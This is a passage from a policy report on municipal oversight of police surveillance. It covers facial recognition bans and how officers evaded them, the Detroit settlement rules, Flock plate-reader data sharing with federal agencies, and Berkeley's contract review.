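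The council had asked the city's Office of the Independent Police Monitor to look into the matter in June 2025. Its staff met the police and Lagarde and planned a written assessment of whether the police had complied, according to its *Monthly Community Report June 2025* (2025). The office is independent, but it had only six full-time employees in 2025 and expected less money in 2026. In its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office complains that it depends on the police for data on use of force and misconduct and can't verify some of it. Face searches would be even harder to verify because a private group holds many of the records.

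In August 2026 the council unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drones (*New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026)). The next month, New Orleans turned down money from a $300 million federal programme for high-tech policing (Ludwig, *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police* (2026)). But the council has not passed the proposal to legalise live face alerts or clearly banned tips from Project NOLA.

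### Detroit's alternative to a ban

Detroit kept facial recognition and tried to control what officers do with a match. Its 2019 policy limited searches to still images in violent crime and home invasion cases, and required regular reports to a civilian board. Even so, in February 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. The software had returned her as a possible match, and the victim had then picked her photo from a lineup.

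A lineup does not independently confirm a facial recognition match. The software searches for people who resemble the suspect, so an innocent person it selects is likely to look familiar to a witness too.

Detroit changed its rules in a June 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested in 2020 after a false facial recognition match. Officers may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a lineup. They need other evidence connecting the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers on the technology's errors and to audit its cases back to 2017. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

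Detroit's three publicly known wrongful arrests all happened before the settlement, so they can't show whether the new rules work. The lineup rule directly addresses the error in Woodruff's case, and the court's backing makes it stronger than an ordinary department policy. The New Orleans Police Department drafted a similar rule in *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*. But such a rule protects people only when officers treat a face search as one, and officers using Project NOLA often did not.

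### Are bans worth what they cost?

Police argue that a ban makes them give up identifications in serious cases, but there is little evidence on how many. San Francisco's officers broke the law at least five times and got no matches. Austin's officers got some useful matches. In New Orleans, the slow, supervised process produced one arrest in about two and a half years. The fast, unsupervised process may have contributed to dozens, but nobody can check that figure because the city didn't track the cases and Project NOLA hasn't published a full list. Some of those arrests would probably have happened anyway, though live facial recognition did help with the escaped inmates in a way that a slow search of still images couldn't have.

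By May 2025, The Post had counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongfully arrested after a face match, up from seven a year earlier. Six of those seven were Black. In one 2022 case, a sheriff's office near New Orleans got a warrant for a man in Georgia over stolen handbags, and he spent a week in jail before the error was discovered. Eight is a small number compared with the many searches American police run, but it is a minimum, because innocent people who never learn that software picked them out can't report their cases.

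The software has improved a lot since 2019, when a federal study found higher error rates for people of colour, but the gap has not disappeared everywhere. In December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory published tests of the system that British police use to search their national database. At one of the lower match thresholds, searches for people who weren't in the database wrongly returned a candidate 0.04% of the time for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. A higher threshold reduces these errors but misses more of the people police are looking for. Blurred street images also make any system less reliable, and a person often makes the final choice among the candidates.

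In 2019 and 2020, many cities said they were banning facial recognition mainly because it made mistakes. That argument weakens as the software improves, and a council that bans the technology only for this reason will have to reconsider when mistakes become rare. But better software also strengthens the argument that facial recognition can be used to track people. A perfectly accurate network could follow anyone through the French Quarter, and Stanley reports that officers have already asked Project NOLA to trace where suspects had been before a crime.

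A ban seems the better choice for live scanning, at least until a city can show who is on the watch list and how often the system is wrong. Detroit's rules are a reasonable alternative for searches that use a single photo to investigate a violent crime, if someone outside the police can confirm that officers follow the rules.

### Making a ban possible to check

Once an auditor has found a search, a ban is easier to enforce than detailed rules because, as supporters say, any use is a violation. The department in New Orleans avoided this test by disputing what "use" meant. A ban should therefore explicitly prohibit officers from sending a photo to someone who will run a search, and from receiving or acting on the result, whether the other party is a police force, a company or a volunteer.

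A ban should also require a city's officers to record every face match they receive, with the sender and the case number. San Francisco requires logging of unrequested results, which helps enforcement because failing to log a result is itself a violation, and an auditor doesn't have to prove who asked for it. A city usually can't order another town's police to open their search history, but it can require these records from its own officers.

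Enforcing a ban also requires someone with the right to inspect police records. In both Austin and New Orleans, the proof that police had used facial recognition was in their email, and outsiders got it only through records requests that took months. An inspector general with direct access to that email could search it every quarter for the names of known suppliers. If police had to disclose every face match in the case file, defence lawyers could catch cases that the inspector missed. Neither measure would find an unrecorded tip sent to an officer's personal phone, and officers in New Orleans have received tips on their personal phones.

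## How do federal agencies and other police forces reach local data?

Federal agents and distant police forces mostly reach a city's plate-reader data through the same search system that the city's own officers use, and they seldom need a warrant. The camera company links its customers' databases into a shared network, so an officer in one city can look up a car in every other city whose settings allow it. A council can write strict rules for its own police without knowing who else is searching the city's data.

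### One query, thousands of cities

Flock runs the largest of these networks, with more than 80,000 cameras in 49 states. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) reports that each customer can keep its data to itself, share it with agencies it names, or open its cameras to all police within a certain distance, in the state or in the whole country. One tick box turns on the widest option, called national lookup. Flock told Congress in August 2025 that 75% of its customers had joined, according to The Independent. Members can search one another's data, so a department that joins to follow cars out of state also opens its own cameras to every other member.

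An officer searches by entering a reason and either a plate number or a description, such as a make, a colour or a roof rack. The software checks every network open to that officer and returns the times and places where cameras recorded the car. The police in Renton, near Seattle, had a list of 91 outside organisations that shared data with them. Their logs showed searches across as many as 6,511 networks.

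In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office used the license plate camera system to look for a woman and entered the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". Adams (2025) reported in *Illinois license plate cameras used illegally by out-of-state police, Giannoulias says* that the search covered more than 83,000 cameras. Some of the cameras were in Illinois and Washington, which protect access to abortion.

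A use policy could not have stopped this search, because it binds only the department that adopts it and the officer in Texas worked for a different one. Nobody in Illinois or Washington had to approve or even notice the search. In practice, a city's only protection against an outside search is a setting in software that the company runs.

### What Mountain View thought it had approved

Mountain View, a city in Silicon Valley, had tried to keep control of its data. Its council approved a trial of Flock's cameras in May 2024. California law already barred sharing the data with federal and out-of-state agencies, and the city's police wrote a stricter policy that also required other California police agencies to get approval from Mountain View's chief, or someone the chief had chosen, before they could search it. About 75 agencies received that approval.

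Mountain View's first Flock camera went live on 14 August 2024 with the nationwide setting on, and the setting stayed on until November. Agencies that searched the camera's data included offices of the federal firearms bureau, ATF, in Kentucky and Nashville, an air force base in Virginia, and a national recreation area in Nevada, according to the city's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026). The city says ICE was not among them. Flock had kept no records from those months, so it couldn't tell the city whether any search had returned a plate.

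A second setting, which lasted much longer, opened 29 of the city's 30 cameras to police across California. The department didn't turn it off until 5 January 2026. The Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access* (2026) reports that more than 250 agencies the chief had never approved made roughly 600,000 searches between December 2024 and December 2025.

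That is about 1,500 searches a day, but most of the officers involved probably weren't looking for Mountain View's data in particular. A statewide search covers every city with the setting on, so a detective in San Diego looking for a stolen car would add one to Mountain View's total. This is still a problem for oversight, because a handful of improper searches would be very hard to find among so many routine ones.

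The city credits the discovery to an audit by its own police. Chief Mike Canfield told the Voice that the newspaper's records request, filed the previous July, had partly prompted the audit. The department had already been auditing the system regularly, but had mostly checked its own officers' searches. Canfield said he couldn't explain why the problem wasn't caught sooner.

Mountain View and Flock disagree about who turned on the nationwide setting. The city says Flock did, without permission. The Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026) reports the city's account that Flock could not determine how the setting came on or went off. It also quotes a company spokeswoman, who said such settings "are always under the control of the agency". Canfield told the council that Flock had never, in any meeting or training session, presented either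 lookup as something his department could configure.

No public evidence shows whether Flock or someone in the police department turned the setting on. If Flock did, the city didn't control access to its data. If someone in the department did, the city had a control that its police chief didn't know about, and residents would have been no better protected.

In *Message to the Community from Police Chief Mike Canfield* (2026), Canfield admitted that assurances he had given residents "were not grounded in the Flock system's actual practice". He seems to have believed them at the time. An impact report written in good faith would have contained the same mistake, and a council could have missed it even after careful study.

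Even Mountain View's list of approved agencies included the El Cajon police, whom California's attorney general was already suing for sharing license plate data with other states. El Cajon had searched Mountain View's data roughly 7,000 times in a year. Mountain View's police department cut off its access only after the Voice asked about it.

Canfield switched off all the cameras on 2 February 2026. By the time the council ended the contract later that month, the city had spent $154,650 on it.

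### Accounts for federal agencies

Some federal agencies had their own accounts. Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) lists seven trial projects with them, starting with the FBI in July 2021. Two were with ATF offices in Louisville, Kentucky, and Nashville, and both were running when ATF offices in those cities searched Mountain View's camera. The shortest gave two months of access to Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), which traditionally investigates trafficking and other serious crime. The last ran from 9 May to 24 August 2025 with Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol.

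Cities learned of the CBP trial from journalists. Marlow and Stanley (2026) report in *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as it Repeatedly Lies to City Councils* that, before the trial became public, the police chief in Loveland, Colorado, asked Flock about federal access and was told that federal agencies no longer had any. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* found that CBP had regularly searched almost the entire network. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, conceded in *Ensuring Local Compliance* that the company had "communicated poorly" and had not created separate permissions for federal users.

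The best evidence of what this meant for individual cities comes from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights. In July 2025 its researchers requested records from 48 police agencies in Washington State that used Flock, and by publication that October they had reviewed records from 35 jurisdictions. They compared lists of the organisations each agency had chosen to share with against logs of every outside search of its cameras.

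At least eight agencies had given the Border Patrol direct access. At least ten others had not, but their logs still contained Border Patrol searches. In all, the researchers found such searches in the logs of 17 agencies. The searches ran from 9 May to 24 August, the same dates as Flock's CBP trial.

The researchers could not establish how the Border Patrol had reached the ten departments' data. The departments may have ticked the box for national lookup without understanding that it gave federal users access, or the trial account may have bypassed their choices. Renton, Prosser, Olympia and Mount Vernon all had lists of sharing partners that included no organisation from outside the state. The Border Patrol searched Renton's and Prosser's data but not Olympia's or Mount Vernon's, so an official could not have told from the list whether a department's data was exposed.

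A department could give direct permission without knowing what it had agreed to. Auburn and Lakewood were among the eight departments that had shared data with the Border Patrol. Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies* reports that officials in both cities, and in Renton, said they were unaware of the searches until the researchers told them. All three departments then changed their arrangements. Some others had apparently never checked. Sedro-Woolley refused the researchers' request, saying it had never run either report and so had no records to release.

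Refusing individual requests did not stop immigration searches in Twin Falls, Idaho, either. Police there told News From The States that they turned down weekly requests for access from the FBI and immigration authorities. The immigration searches came in through national lookup until the department left it.

### Searches as a favour

A federal agent without an account can ask a local officer to search. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* revealed the practice in May 2025, using logs from the police in Danville, Illinois. The logs listed more than 4,000 searches by state and local police that either were for federal agencies or had a possible immigration focus. ICE had no contract with Flock, but officers had typed "ICE" or "immigration" as the reason for their searches.

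In Washington, a user at the Yakima County sheriff's office made two searches marked "ICE" on 23 May 2025. The searches appeared in the logs of at least ten other agencies in the state. The university's researchers also cite a local blog, DivestSPD. It reported that federal agents had emailed police mailing lists to ask for Flock searches, and that officers from several departments ran them.

San Francisco's and Austin's bans on facial recognition failed in the same way. With plate readers, though, an officer who runs a search as a favour can also search the cameras of thousands of cities without their knowledge.

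In some places, such searches are part of officers' official duties. 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* describes a January 2026 log from Ball State University in Indiana, which recorded 38 searches of the university's cameras by Florida's wildlife police for immigration reasons. Each search also covered more than 5,000 other networks. These officers usually protect endangered species and investigate boating accidents, but the governor had enrolled nearly 800 of them in 287(g), a federal programme that gives state and local police some immigration powers. *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that police in more than 2,300 departments now assist ICE in some way.

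Flock replied that it blocks such searches in states where helping immigration enforcement is illegal and lets customers elsewhere decide. Many of the Florida searches may therefore have been lawful. But if a city switches off federal sharing and stays in national lookup, its data can still be searched for immigration enforcement, because a Florida wildlife officer counts as state police rather than federal.

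Joint investigations also make it harder to tell local searches from federal ones. Police in Kent, Washington, made searches marked "HSI assist" in January and July 2025. *Documented Misuse*, a page on the activist site fuckflock.pages.dev, lists a case in which an ATF agent used the Loveland police's account for searches marked "ICE". If an agent does this and gives an innocuous reason, the search will look like ordinary local police work in the log.

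Federal agencies can also get local data without searching for it. Plate readers compare each passing car with "hotlists" of wanted vehicles, many of which come from an FBI database. ICE alone fills one list, called Immigration Violator, which includes plates linked to warrants that ICE issues without a judge. If a department subscribes, its officers get an alert whenever a listed car passes, and they may tell ICE or stop the car themselves. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) found that the police in Sparks, Nevada, used the list although their public policy prohibited immigration enforcement. Only 13 agencies had answered EFF's records requests, too few to estimate how common this is.

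Federal agencies can also demand records with a subpoena or a warrant, and a city cannot block either by changing a setting. It is unclear how often agencies do this with license plate data, because almost all the evidence comes from search logs, and files that a city or company hands over under a subpoena may not appear in those logs.

### What state laws forbid

Several states have tried to stop the sharing by law. They restrict different things, and this affects how anyone could prove a violation.

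| State | What the law restricts | What an investigator has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| California | Sharing with federal or out-of-state agencies | Who searched |
| Virginia | Federal access, and use outside certain criminal investigations | Who searched, and why |
| Illinois | Sharing for immigration or abortion enforcement; outside agencies must first promise in writing not to do this | Why they searched, or whether they had promised |
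| Washington, since 2026 | Use for immigration or reproductive healthcare enforcement | Why they searched |

Before 2026, Washington State relied on a general law against using local police resources for civil immigration enforcement. Its new plate-reader law caps data storage at 21 days, according to fuckflock.pages.dev.

Illinois has done the most to check compliance. After the Texas abortion search, Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias examined the system in Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb. Outside agencies had searched it 262 times for immigration reasons in about three and a half months, and the village had given them access without the written promise. Flock says it built this promise into its software in June 2024, a year before Giannoulias reported his findings.

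Giannoulias's office then audited a sample of 12 local police agencies. In August 2025 it found that CBP had access to Illinois cameras, and Giannoulias ordered Flock to shut off that access. According to his announcement, which the Citizen Newspaper Group published as *Giannoulias' Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*, Flock's leadership had been unaware of the CBP trial. If that is right, the company could not have given its customers an accurate answer about federal access, even if it was being honest.

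The audit covered twelve agencies, a small share of the state's police, so it can't show how widespread improper searches were. It did establish that the access existed, though none of the departments had reported it. A few weeks later the office found that police in Forest Park had given CBP access through a system from another supplier, Motorola Solutions (the Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias' Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*), so changing suppliers would not by itself have solved the problem.

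Illinois law requires agencies outside the state to promise in writing not to use the data for immigration or abortion cases. Fourteen Illinois departments that published their sharing partners listed a total of 551 agencies outside the state. *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* (Adams, 2025) reported that the law has no specific penalty for a violation and that Flock, the camera company, disputed that it had broken the law.

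### "Investigation", "." and "hehehe"

California's rule is the easiest to check because the log shows which agency searched. An auditor who finds an air force base in Virginia in the log can identify a violation without knowing the reason for the search. Under a law like Illinois's, the purpose of the search matters, and the usual evidence of purpose is whatever reason the officer typed.

Officers often give little explanation for their searches. Dave Maass of EFF told the Wisconsin Examiner about logs of 11.4 million searches over six months. Officers entered only the word "investigation" as the reason for about 14.5% of them (some 1.65 million), and only dots for 22,743. One officer in Waukesha, Wisconsin, had entered a single full stop as the reason for nearly 400 searches. The department gave the officer extra training after the newspaper asked about the searches.

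Some of this vagueness is probably laziness, but some police have been coached. A police intelligence centre near Houston, whose members include the FBI and ICE, advised officers to be "as vague as permissible", according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be 'as Vague as Permissible'*. The centre was worried that people could use published logs to retaliate against the police. The concern has some basis, since a detailed log could tip off a suspect or expose a victim. But the early discoveries about ICE depended on officers writing "ICE" in the logs, so if the word becomes rarer, that won't show that the searches have stopped.

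Cities and Flock also withhold what officers write in search logs. Mountain View's police blacked out the whole column of reasons before giving their logs to the Voice, because it might contain personal information. In December 2025, Flock began masking sensitive fields in the logs it gives cities of searches by outside agencies. Flock says this protects officers and active investigations.

Flock has tried to make the reasons officers give for searches more reliable, but its changes cannot verify that those reasons are true. From June 2025 it blocked searches containing words related to immigration or abortion in certain states, and from December it required officers to choose a type of offence from a menu. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* says that officers got past the word filter by entering "investigation" or even "hehehe", and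 that the menu only shows them which answers are acceptable.

### The case for sharing

Police have a good reason to want these networks, because criminals drive across city limits and the United States has about 18,000 police agencies, many of them tiny. In October 2025 the police chief of SeaTac, Washington, defended national lookup to his council as a way to follow a suspect into another state (Sinclair, 2025). Langley (2026), in *Fewer Victims, Stronger Safeguards*, cites the several-day search for the gunman in a mass shooting at Brown University.

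Mountain View's police chief, Canfield, had lost confidence in Flock and had little reason to overstate the value of its cameras. He still reported that they had helped identify or arrest 41 suspects. Working with other cities, his officers used license plate data to help find a carjacking suspect in San Francisco and rescue a kidnapping victim in San Jose.

Both of those cities are in California, so state law would have allowed the sharing, and so would Mountain View's own policy, with the chief's approval. Some cases do need wider sharing. In *Network Sharing, Use Cases, Federal Cooperation*, Flock describes police in Taylor, Michigan, working with HSI against a child sex trafficking ring. But the public evidence is mostly individual successes like these. Nobody has published a count of cases that police solved through national lookup and could not have solved by asking the other department.

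The examples are a good argument for sharing data quickly in serious cases, but a much weaker one for giving every officer in the country standing access to every camera. A city can approve nearby departments in advance and review distant requests one at a time, which slows some requests but means someone local has to approve access. Mountain View designed its programme to work roughly this way, but the software did not follow that design.

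### Who can close the door?

California has restricted the sharing of plate data since 2015, two years before Flock was founded. Yet Flock offered national lookup to Californian police until March 2025, when it disabled the feature for all of them. It later notified the state's agencies that they could no longer share with federal or out-of-state agencies "either deliberately or by mistake". The software change prevented sharing that the law, which relied on police departments to obey it, had failed to prevent for years.

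A rule that binds only the police doesn't work when the company running the system controls data sharing. Mountain View's police could follow their policy fully and still leave the data open to outside agencies, because the policy assumed that the system shared only what they had approved. To protect a city, the law also has to bind the company. For example, it could require the company to keep sharing off until the city agrees in writing, to notify the city whenever a setting changes, and to keep its records long enough for someone to investigate. Such records would have let Mountain View find out whether federal agencies had received any license plate data.

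Flock now does some of this voluntarily. Since August 2025 federal agencies can't use the statewide or national lookups, and since January 2026 any police department can turn off all federal sharing with one switch. In March 2026 Langley announced a new relationship with federal law enforcement, under which a local agency must make itself visible to federal users and then accept each request. This improves on the 2025 trials, but Langley also wrote that Flock can't publicly discuss certain law enforcement contracts, so a city may still be unable to find out who the company's federal customers are.

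In August 2026 the company announced further changes that will be compulsory for police customers by 1 January 2027. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your*, report that officers will have to enter a code from their department's records system that ties each search to a case. This is more promising than a menu because an auditor can look up the case and check whether the search was related to it. Cities will also be able to choose which types of offence outsiders may search their data for.

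Flock will also require software that flags unusual searches and locks the user out until the department has reviewed them. The ACLU objects that the software has not been independently evaluated. Departments have caught some misuse with Flock's existing audit function, which was voluntary. That August, the police in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees accused of offences such as looking up friends and family, after the audit function alerted the department. The new software will be less useful against searches that the user's own department approves of, such as the ones in Florida, because that department does the review.

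The simplest of the August changes, a shorter storage period, may do the most to limit access. Flock is cutting its standard period from 30 days to seven, with longer storage for evidence in a particular case. Nobody can search or subpoena a deleted record, whatever route they use or reason they give. Shorter storage doesn't affect hotlist alerts, because the camera sends them as the car goes by.

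## Can vendors, donors and software updates put tools outside the review?

Yes, but gifts are a smaller problem than new features in tools the city already has. The better ordinances treat a donated or borrowed tool as an acquisition, so a department needs the council's approval even if it pays nothing. They work less well for new features, because the police can gain these without buying or installing anything.

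### Gifts, grants and free trials

Berkeley has some of the clearest wording on gifts. Its Municipal Code's *City Council Approval Requirement* requires the city manager to get the council's approval before seeking a grant for surveillance technology, accepting a donation of it, or getting it "without the exchange of monies or consideration". That phrase would cover a free trial or a loan from a police foundation. The Palo Alto Municipal Code's *Surveillance and Privacy Protections* (2018) also requires a council vote on contracts "of any type and any amount" for new surveillance technology, so staff can't avoid the council by keeping the price low.

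These rules still depend on staff recognising a product as surveillance technology. In July 2025 Berkeley's council accepted a $1 million grant for work against gun violence. The city's application budgeted $125,504 for investigative software, which lets officers search police reports, plate records and other data in one place. The council didn't get a report on that software until June 2026. By then staff were treating it as surveillance technology. If they were right, the code required the report before the city applied for the grant. San Diego decided that its ordinance didn't apply to a similar product.

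### How traffic sensors became police cameras

San Diego's police got their first camera network, the streetlight project described earlier, without asking for it. The city council unanimously approved the contract with a General Electric subsidiary in December 2016, after the proposal went through its Environment Committee, according to the San Diego City Attorney's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020). NBC Los Angeles reports that the council also heard about savings on lighting.

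In August 2018, San Diego detectives investigating a downtown homicide realised that a streetlight camera overlooked the scene and asked for the footage. They soon had direct access to the network. The police department's written procedure for using it is dated March 2019, seven months after the first request. According to the department's *Cases Using Streetlight Footage*, detectives had obtained footage 322 times by the time the cameras were turned off in 2020, and called it critical or helpful in 185 of those cases.

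Many of the cases on the City Attorney's list were serious, including 44 homicides or attempted homicides, but the list also includes 11 cases of vandalism and one of illegal dumping. *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance* (Goodman and Paul, 2020) reports that police accessed the footage at least 35 times in five days during the Black Lives Matter protests of May and June 2020, partly to investigate misdemeanours. That year the city also switched off the stream of traffic data, one of the project's original selling points, which left the system "exclusively a tool for local police", according to Voice of San Diego.

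Berkeley's code seems to address this situation by requiring the city manager to get a new vote before using an approved tool "for a purpose, or in a manner not previously approved by the City Council". That clause might not have helped in San Diego, where the 2016 ordinance listed "public safety" among the uses of the streetlights, next to traffic control and parking, and the contract described a service for viewing photos and video from them. The San Diego City Attorney pointed to both documents in 2020, when council members asked what they had been told. Goodman and Paul conclude that the surveillance was in plain sight from the start and that nobody was responsible for noticing it. A rule on new purposes restricts little when the first approval covers something as broad as "public safety", because few police uses would count as new.

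The city also had trouble turning the cameras off. Its contract expired in June 2020, but the supplier kept them running for the police. *San Diego switches off streetlight sensors pending regulation* (Wray, 2020) quotes a mayor's spokesman as saying in September that the streetlights could no longer transmit data. But according to Goodman and Paul, the city couldn't disable the cameras without also turning off the lights, and the supplier wouldn't fix this until the city had met its financial commitments. In November, the council voted unanimously for a draft of what became its surveillance ordinance.

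### Berkeley's package

In March 2026, Berkeley's police went to their council in advance with a much larger request. They proposed buying drones, fixed cameras, a link to private cameras and investigative software from Flock, and renewing the contract for the city's 52 Flock plate readers. The first contract terms would cost up to $1.47 million. Everything would feed into one dashboard. When an emergency call came in, an analyst could use it to send a drone, open nearby cameras and look up a car, according to the City of Berkeley's *Public Safety Technology* (2026).

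Under the private camera link, a business or resident could register a camera, which would put a pin on a police map. Owners who also opted in to sharing would let the police see live or recorded video, and could withdraw permission at any time. The police wouldn't own or maintain the cameras, but Berkeley's code still covers the arrangement, because it requires a vote on any agreement with an outside body to use surveillance technology "or the information it provides". New Orleans's rules had no similar clause that would have brought Project NOLA's cameras before the council.

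The city's Police Accountability Board, a civilian body, now does the reviews that Berkeley's code assigns to the Police Review Commission. Its *BMC 2.99 Compliance Review* (2026) found that the police had filed the right documents for the private cameras but left out much of the required content. The use policy didn't say how long footage would be kept and didn't ban monitoring protests. The police planned to start with cameras in five business districts but hadn't examined whether this would concentrate surveillance on particular groups. Their account of other cities' experience was entirely positive and didn't mention that Oakland's privacy commission had voted 4–2 against a policy for linking private cameras to Flock.

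The board still recommended approving the private camera link if the police fixed these problems. It was more worried about what would happen when the police connected all the tools.

### Should a council judge the tools together?

Berkeley's police had written a separate report for each technology, as the ordinance requires. The combined system could identify a car by its plate, pull up video of the surrounding streets and send a drone to follow it. The board wrote in its *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) that no report had assessed these combined capabilities, and it asked for a single assessment of the whole system. It also warned that with one supplier, a security breach or a change in company policy could affect every tool at once, and that the city would lose bargaining power once officers relied on the platform for their work.

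City staff thought a single platform would make oversight easier because every tool would share the same access logs, audit trail and contract terms. They had considered using several suppliers but rejected this because it would scatter the records. They also pointed to 23 public meetings on these technologies over more than three years.

Staff have a point about the logs, since an auditor who wants to know whether an officer followed someone across the city would rather check one log than five. But that is a reason to buy from one company, and it doesn't explain why the council should review the tools one at a time. If anything, the more closely the tools work together, the less the council can learn from a separate report on each.

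### When the software changes

The only problem the board rated "critical" involved a change in software. Berkeley's 2023 policy for fixed cameras barred the police from linking them to plate readers, gunshot detectors, facial recognition or other analytical systems. The new draft deleted that ban and allowed officers to view camera footage and plate data in the same system. Staff presented this as a policy update and filed no new report on the technology.

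The board has the better argument. The code requires both a report and a vote before the city uses a tool in a new manner, and the council could not have already approved something its own policy prohibited. The City of Berkeley itself told the council that a "material change" to an existing technology needs a new report.

Even so, this change reached the council because the old policy had banned it by name, and most new functions won't be named in any policy. Suppose a supplier updates an approved camera system so that an officer can type "man in a red jacket" and get every matching clip from the past month. The cameras are the same and the officer is still investigating a crime, so the department could reasonably say that nothing requiring a vote had changed. Yet a search that would once have taken a team of detectives several days now takes seconds, and officers may start using it for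 much smaller crimes. Berkeley's code doesn't settle whether this is a new "manner" of use.

The duty to ask also falls on the city manager, who may not know about the update. Mountain View's police, for example, didn't notice for more than a year that their cameras were open to searches from across the state.

Berkeley's draft contract would have allowed Flock to make any upgrade it considered necessary to stay competitive, without the city's consent. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board blames this kind of clause for what happened in Mountain View, though Flock says its customers control those settings. The board wanted Flock to get written consent before it activated or changed features affecting who can access, share or look up data. That requirement would probably cover a new search tool, but it might not cover software that drafts police reports from an officer's recordings, because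 that software changes what the police do with data they already have.

### Who owns the data, and who can use it?

The board objected to several other terms in the draft contract.

| Subject | Draft contract | What the board wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymised city data | Flock can use it permanently to develop products | The right ends with the contract |
| Flock's liability | No more than the previous 12 months' fees | A higher limit for breaches and unauthorised access |
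| Sale of Flock | The contract can pass to the buyer without the city's consent | The city must agree first |
| Leaving early | The city must prove a material breach that Flock fails to fix in 30 days | The city can leave on reasonable notice |

Flock and Berkeley's staff both maintained that the city owned its data and controlled who received it. Under the draft, Flock could give data to a government agency only in response to a legal request and with the city's written consent. Staff also said that Flock had accepted every change the City Attorney proposed and agreed to financial penalties for unauthorised disclosures.

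Owning the data gives a city less control than it seems to. The draft made the city the owner but also gave Flock a permanent licence to use anonymised versions of the data. Plate records are hard to anonymise because a car that leaves the same street every morning and parks at the same office probably belongs to someone who lives and works there.

Staff had also asked other cities about their much-publicised problems with Flock, and concluded that overly permissive default settings had caused them and that Flock had not overridden anyone's choices. Mountain View disputes this in its own case, and even if staff are right, Flock chose those defaults.

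Trevor Chandler, who represented Flock at the council's meeting in May, conceded that the company "could have and should have done many things better". He said it had fixed the problems in 2025, according to The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026). He also said that Flock was the only major plate-reader company without an ICE contract. Council member Rashi Kesarwani found his explanation reassuring, but Mayor Adena Ishii said, "I just don't trust Flock."

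### How a supplier can shape the review

Flock offered Berkeley 10% off the new products, worth more than $100,000, if the city signed by the end of March. The Police Accountability Board received the draft contract less than 27 hours before the meeting where it had to discuss it. None of the police reports on the individual tools had disclosed the terms the board objected to.

Some of the text in Berkeley's review documents also comes from suppliers, because the city's ordinance requires each report to include the manufacturer's description of its product. The report on private cameras quoted promotional text from Flock and its competitor Axon. A council committee later asked the police to take out references to particular companies, and staff reworded the report to make clear that they hadn't chosen a vendor.

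In a draft memo published in the board's *Regular Meeting Supplemental Packet No.1* (2026), vice-chair Leah Wilson reports that city staff had named Flock as a possible source of plate readers in 2021, before any competitive evaluation. She also reports that Berkeley had no record of ever putting its business with the company out to bid. The city instead bought from Flock through cooperative purchasing, in which one public agency runs a competition and others buy under the resulting contract.

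Wilson objected that Flock had insisted on replacing that contract's standard terms with its own, so Berkeley would sign different terms from those evaluated by the agency running the competition. Staff replied in a May supplement, also titled *Public Safety Technology* (City of Berkeley, 2026), that the city was using the cooperative contract only for its prices. They said Berkeley's negotiated agreement would override Flock's standard terms, including any that users accept by clicking online.

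That addresses the concern about hidden terms, but not the one about competition. According to the memo, the Berkeley police said they chose this route because it didn't require a competitive process. Similarly, the City of Oakland's *OPD Community Safety Cameras Policy And FLOCK Agreement* requested a waiver of competitive bidding for the Flock contract that the council approved in December 2025.

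None of this is evidence of improper lobbying. Discounts with deadlines are ordinary sales practice, and cooperative purchasing is legal and can save staff a lot of work. But officials use a surveillance review to decide whether a city should have plate readers, even though many of the risks depend on which vendor supplies them and what the contract allows.

### What Berkeley's council decided

On 7 May 2026, after hearing from 156 speakers, the council voted 8–1 against proceeding with the full Flock agreement. It then voted 5–4 to keep the plate readers for another 12 months and to seek competitive bids for each tool and for connecting them, according to the Berkeley City Council's *Annotated Agenda* (2026). Staff were to explore a penalty of $290,000 per violation when negotiating the extension. The council also approved amended policies for drones and fixed cameras, sent the private camera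 plan to a committee, and asked the city manager to draft an amendment to the surveillance ordinance adding a violation and termination clause for suppliers.

The policies for private cameras and investigative software returned to the council on 30 June with tighter rules. Officers may watch a private camera live only during an active incident. They must first enter the incident number in the system, and they must stop watching when the incident closes. The system may not carry sound. Auditors will check a sample of the access logs twice a year. The *Annotated Agenda* for 30 June (Berkeley City Council, 2026) records that the council approved both policies 6–1, with one abstention.

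The software's policy partly addresses the board's concern about combined tools. It covers searches across plate readers, fixed cameras and drones, and requires officers to follow the stricter policy when two apply. But the council approved each technology based on a separate report, without the whole-system assessment the board had requested.

Private ownership also leaves a gap in storage limits. A shop may keep its video longer than the police are allowed to keep theirs, so officers could reach footage they would have had to delete from a city camera. Staff have asked the City Attorney whether having a permanent link to such footage puts the city in a different legal position from having an officer walk in and ask for a copy.

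The council also approved the request for bids, which covers six components that the city can buy separately or together. The whole package could cost up to $2.4 million. The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley police hope to seek bids soon for drones, cameras* (2026) reports that nobody had said when a contract would return for a vote. The council can still change both policies before it authorises a contract.

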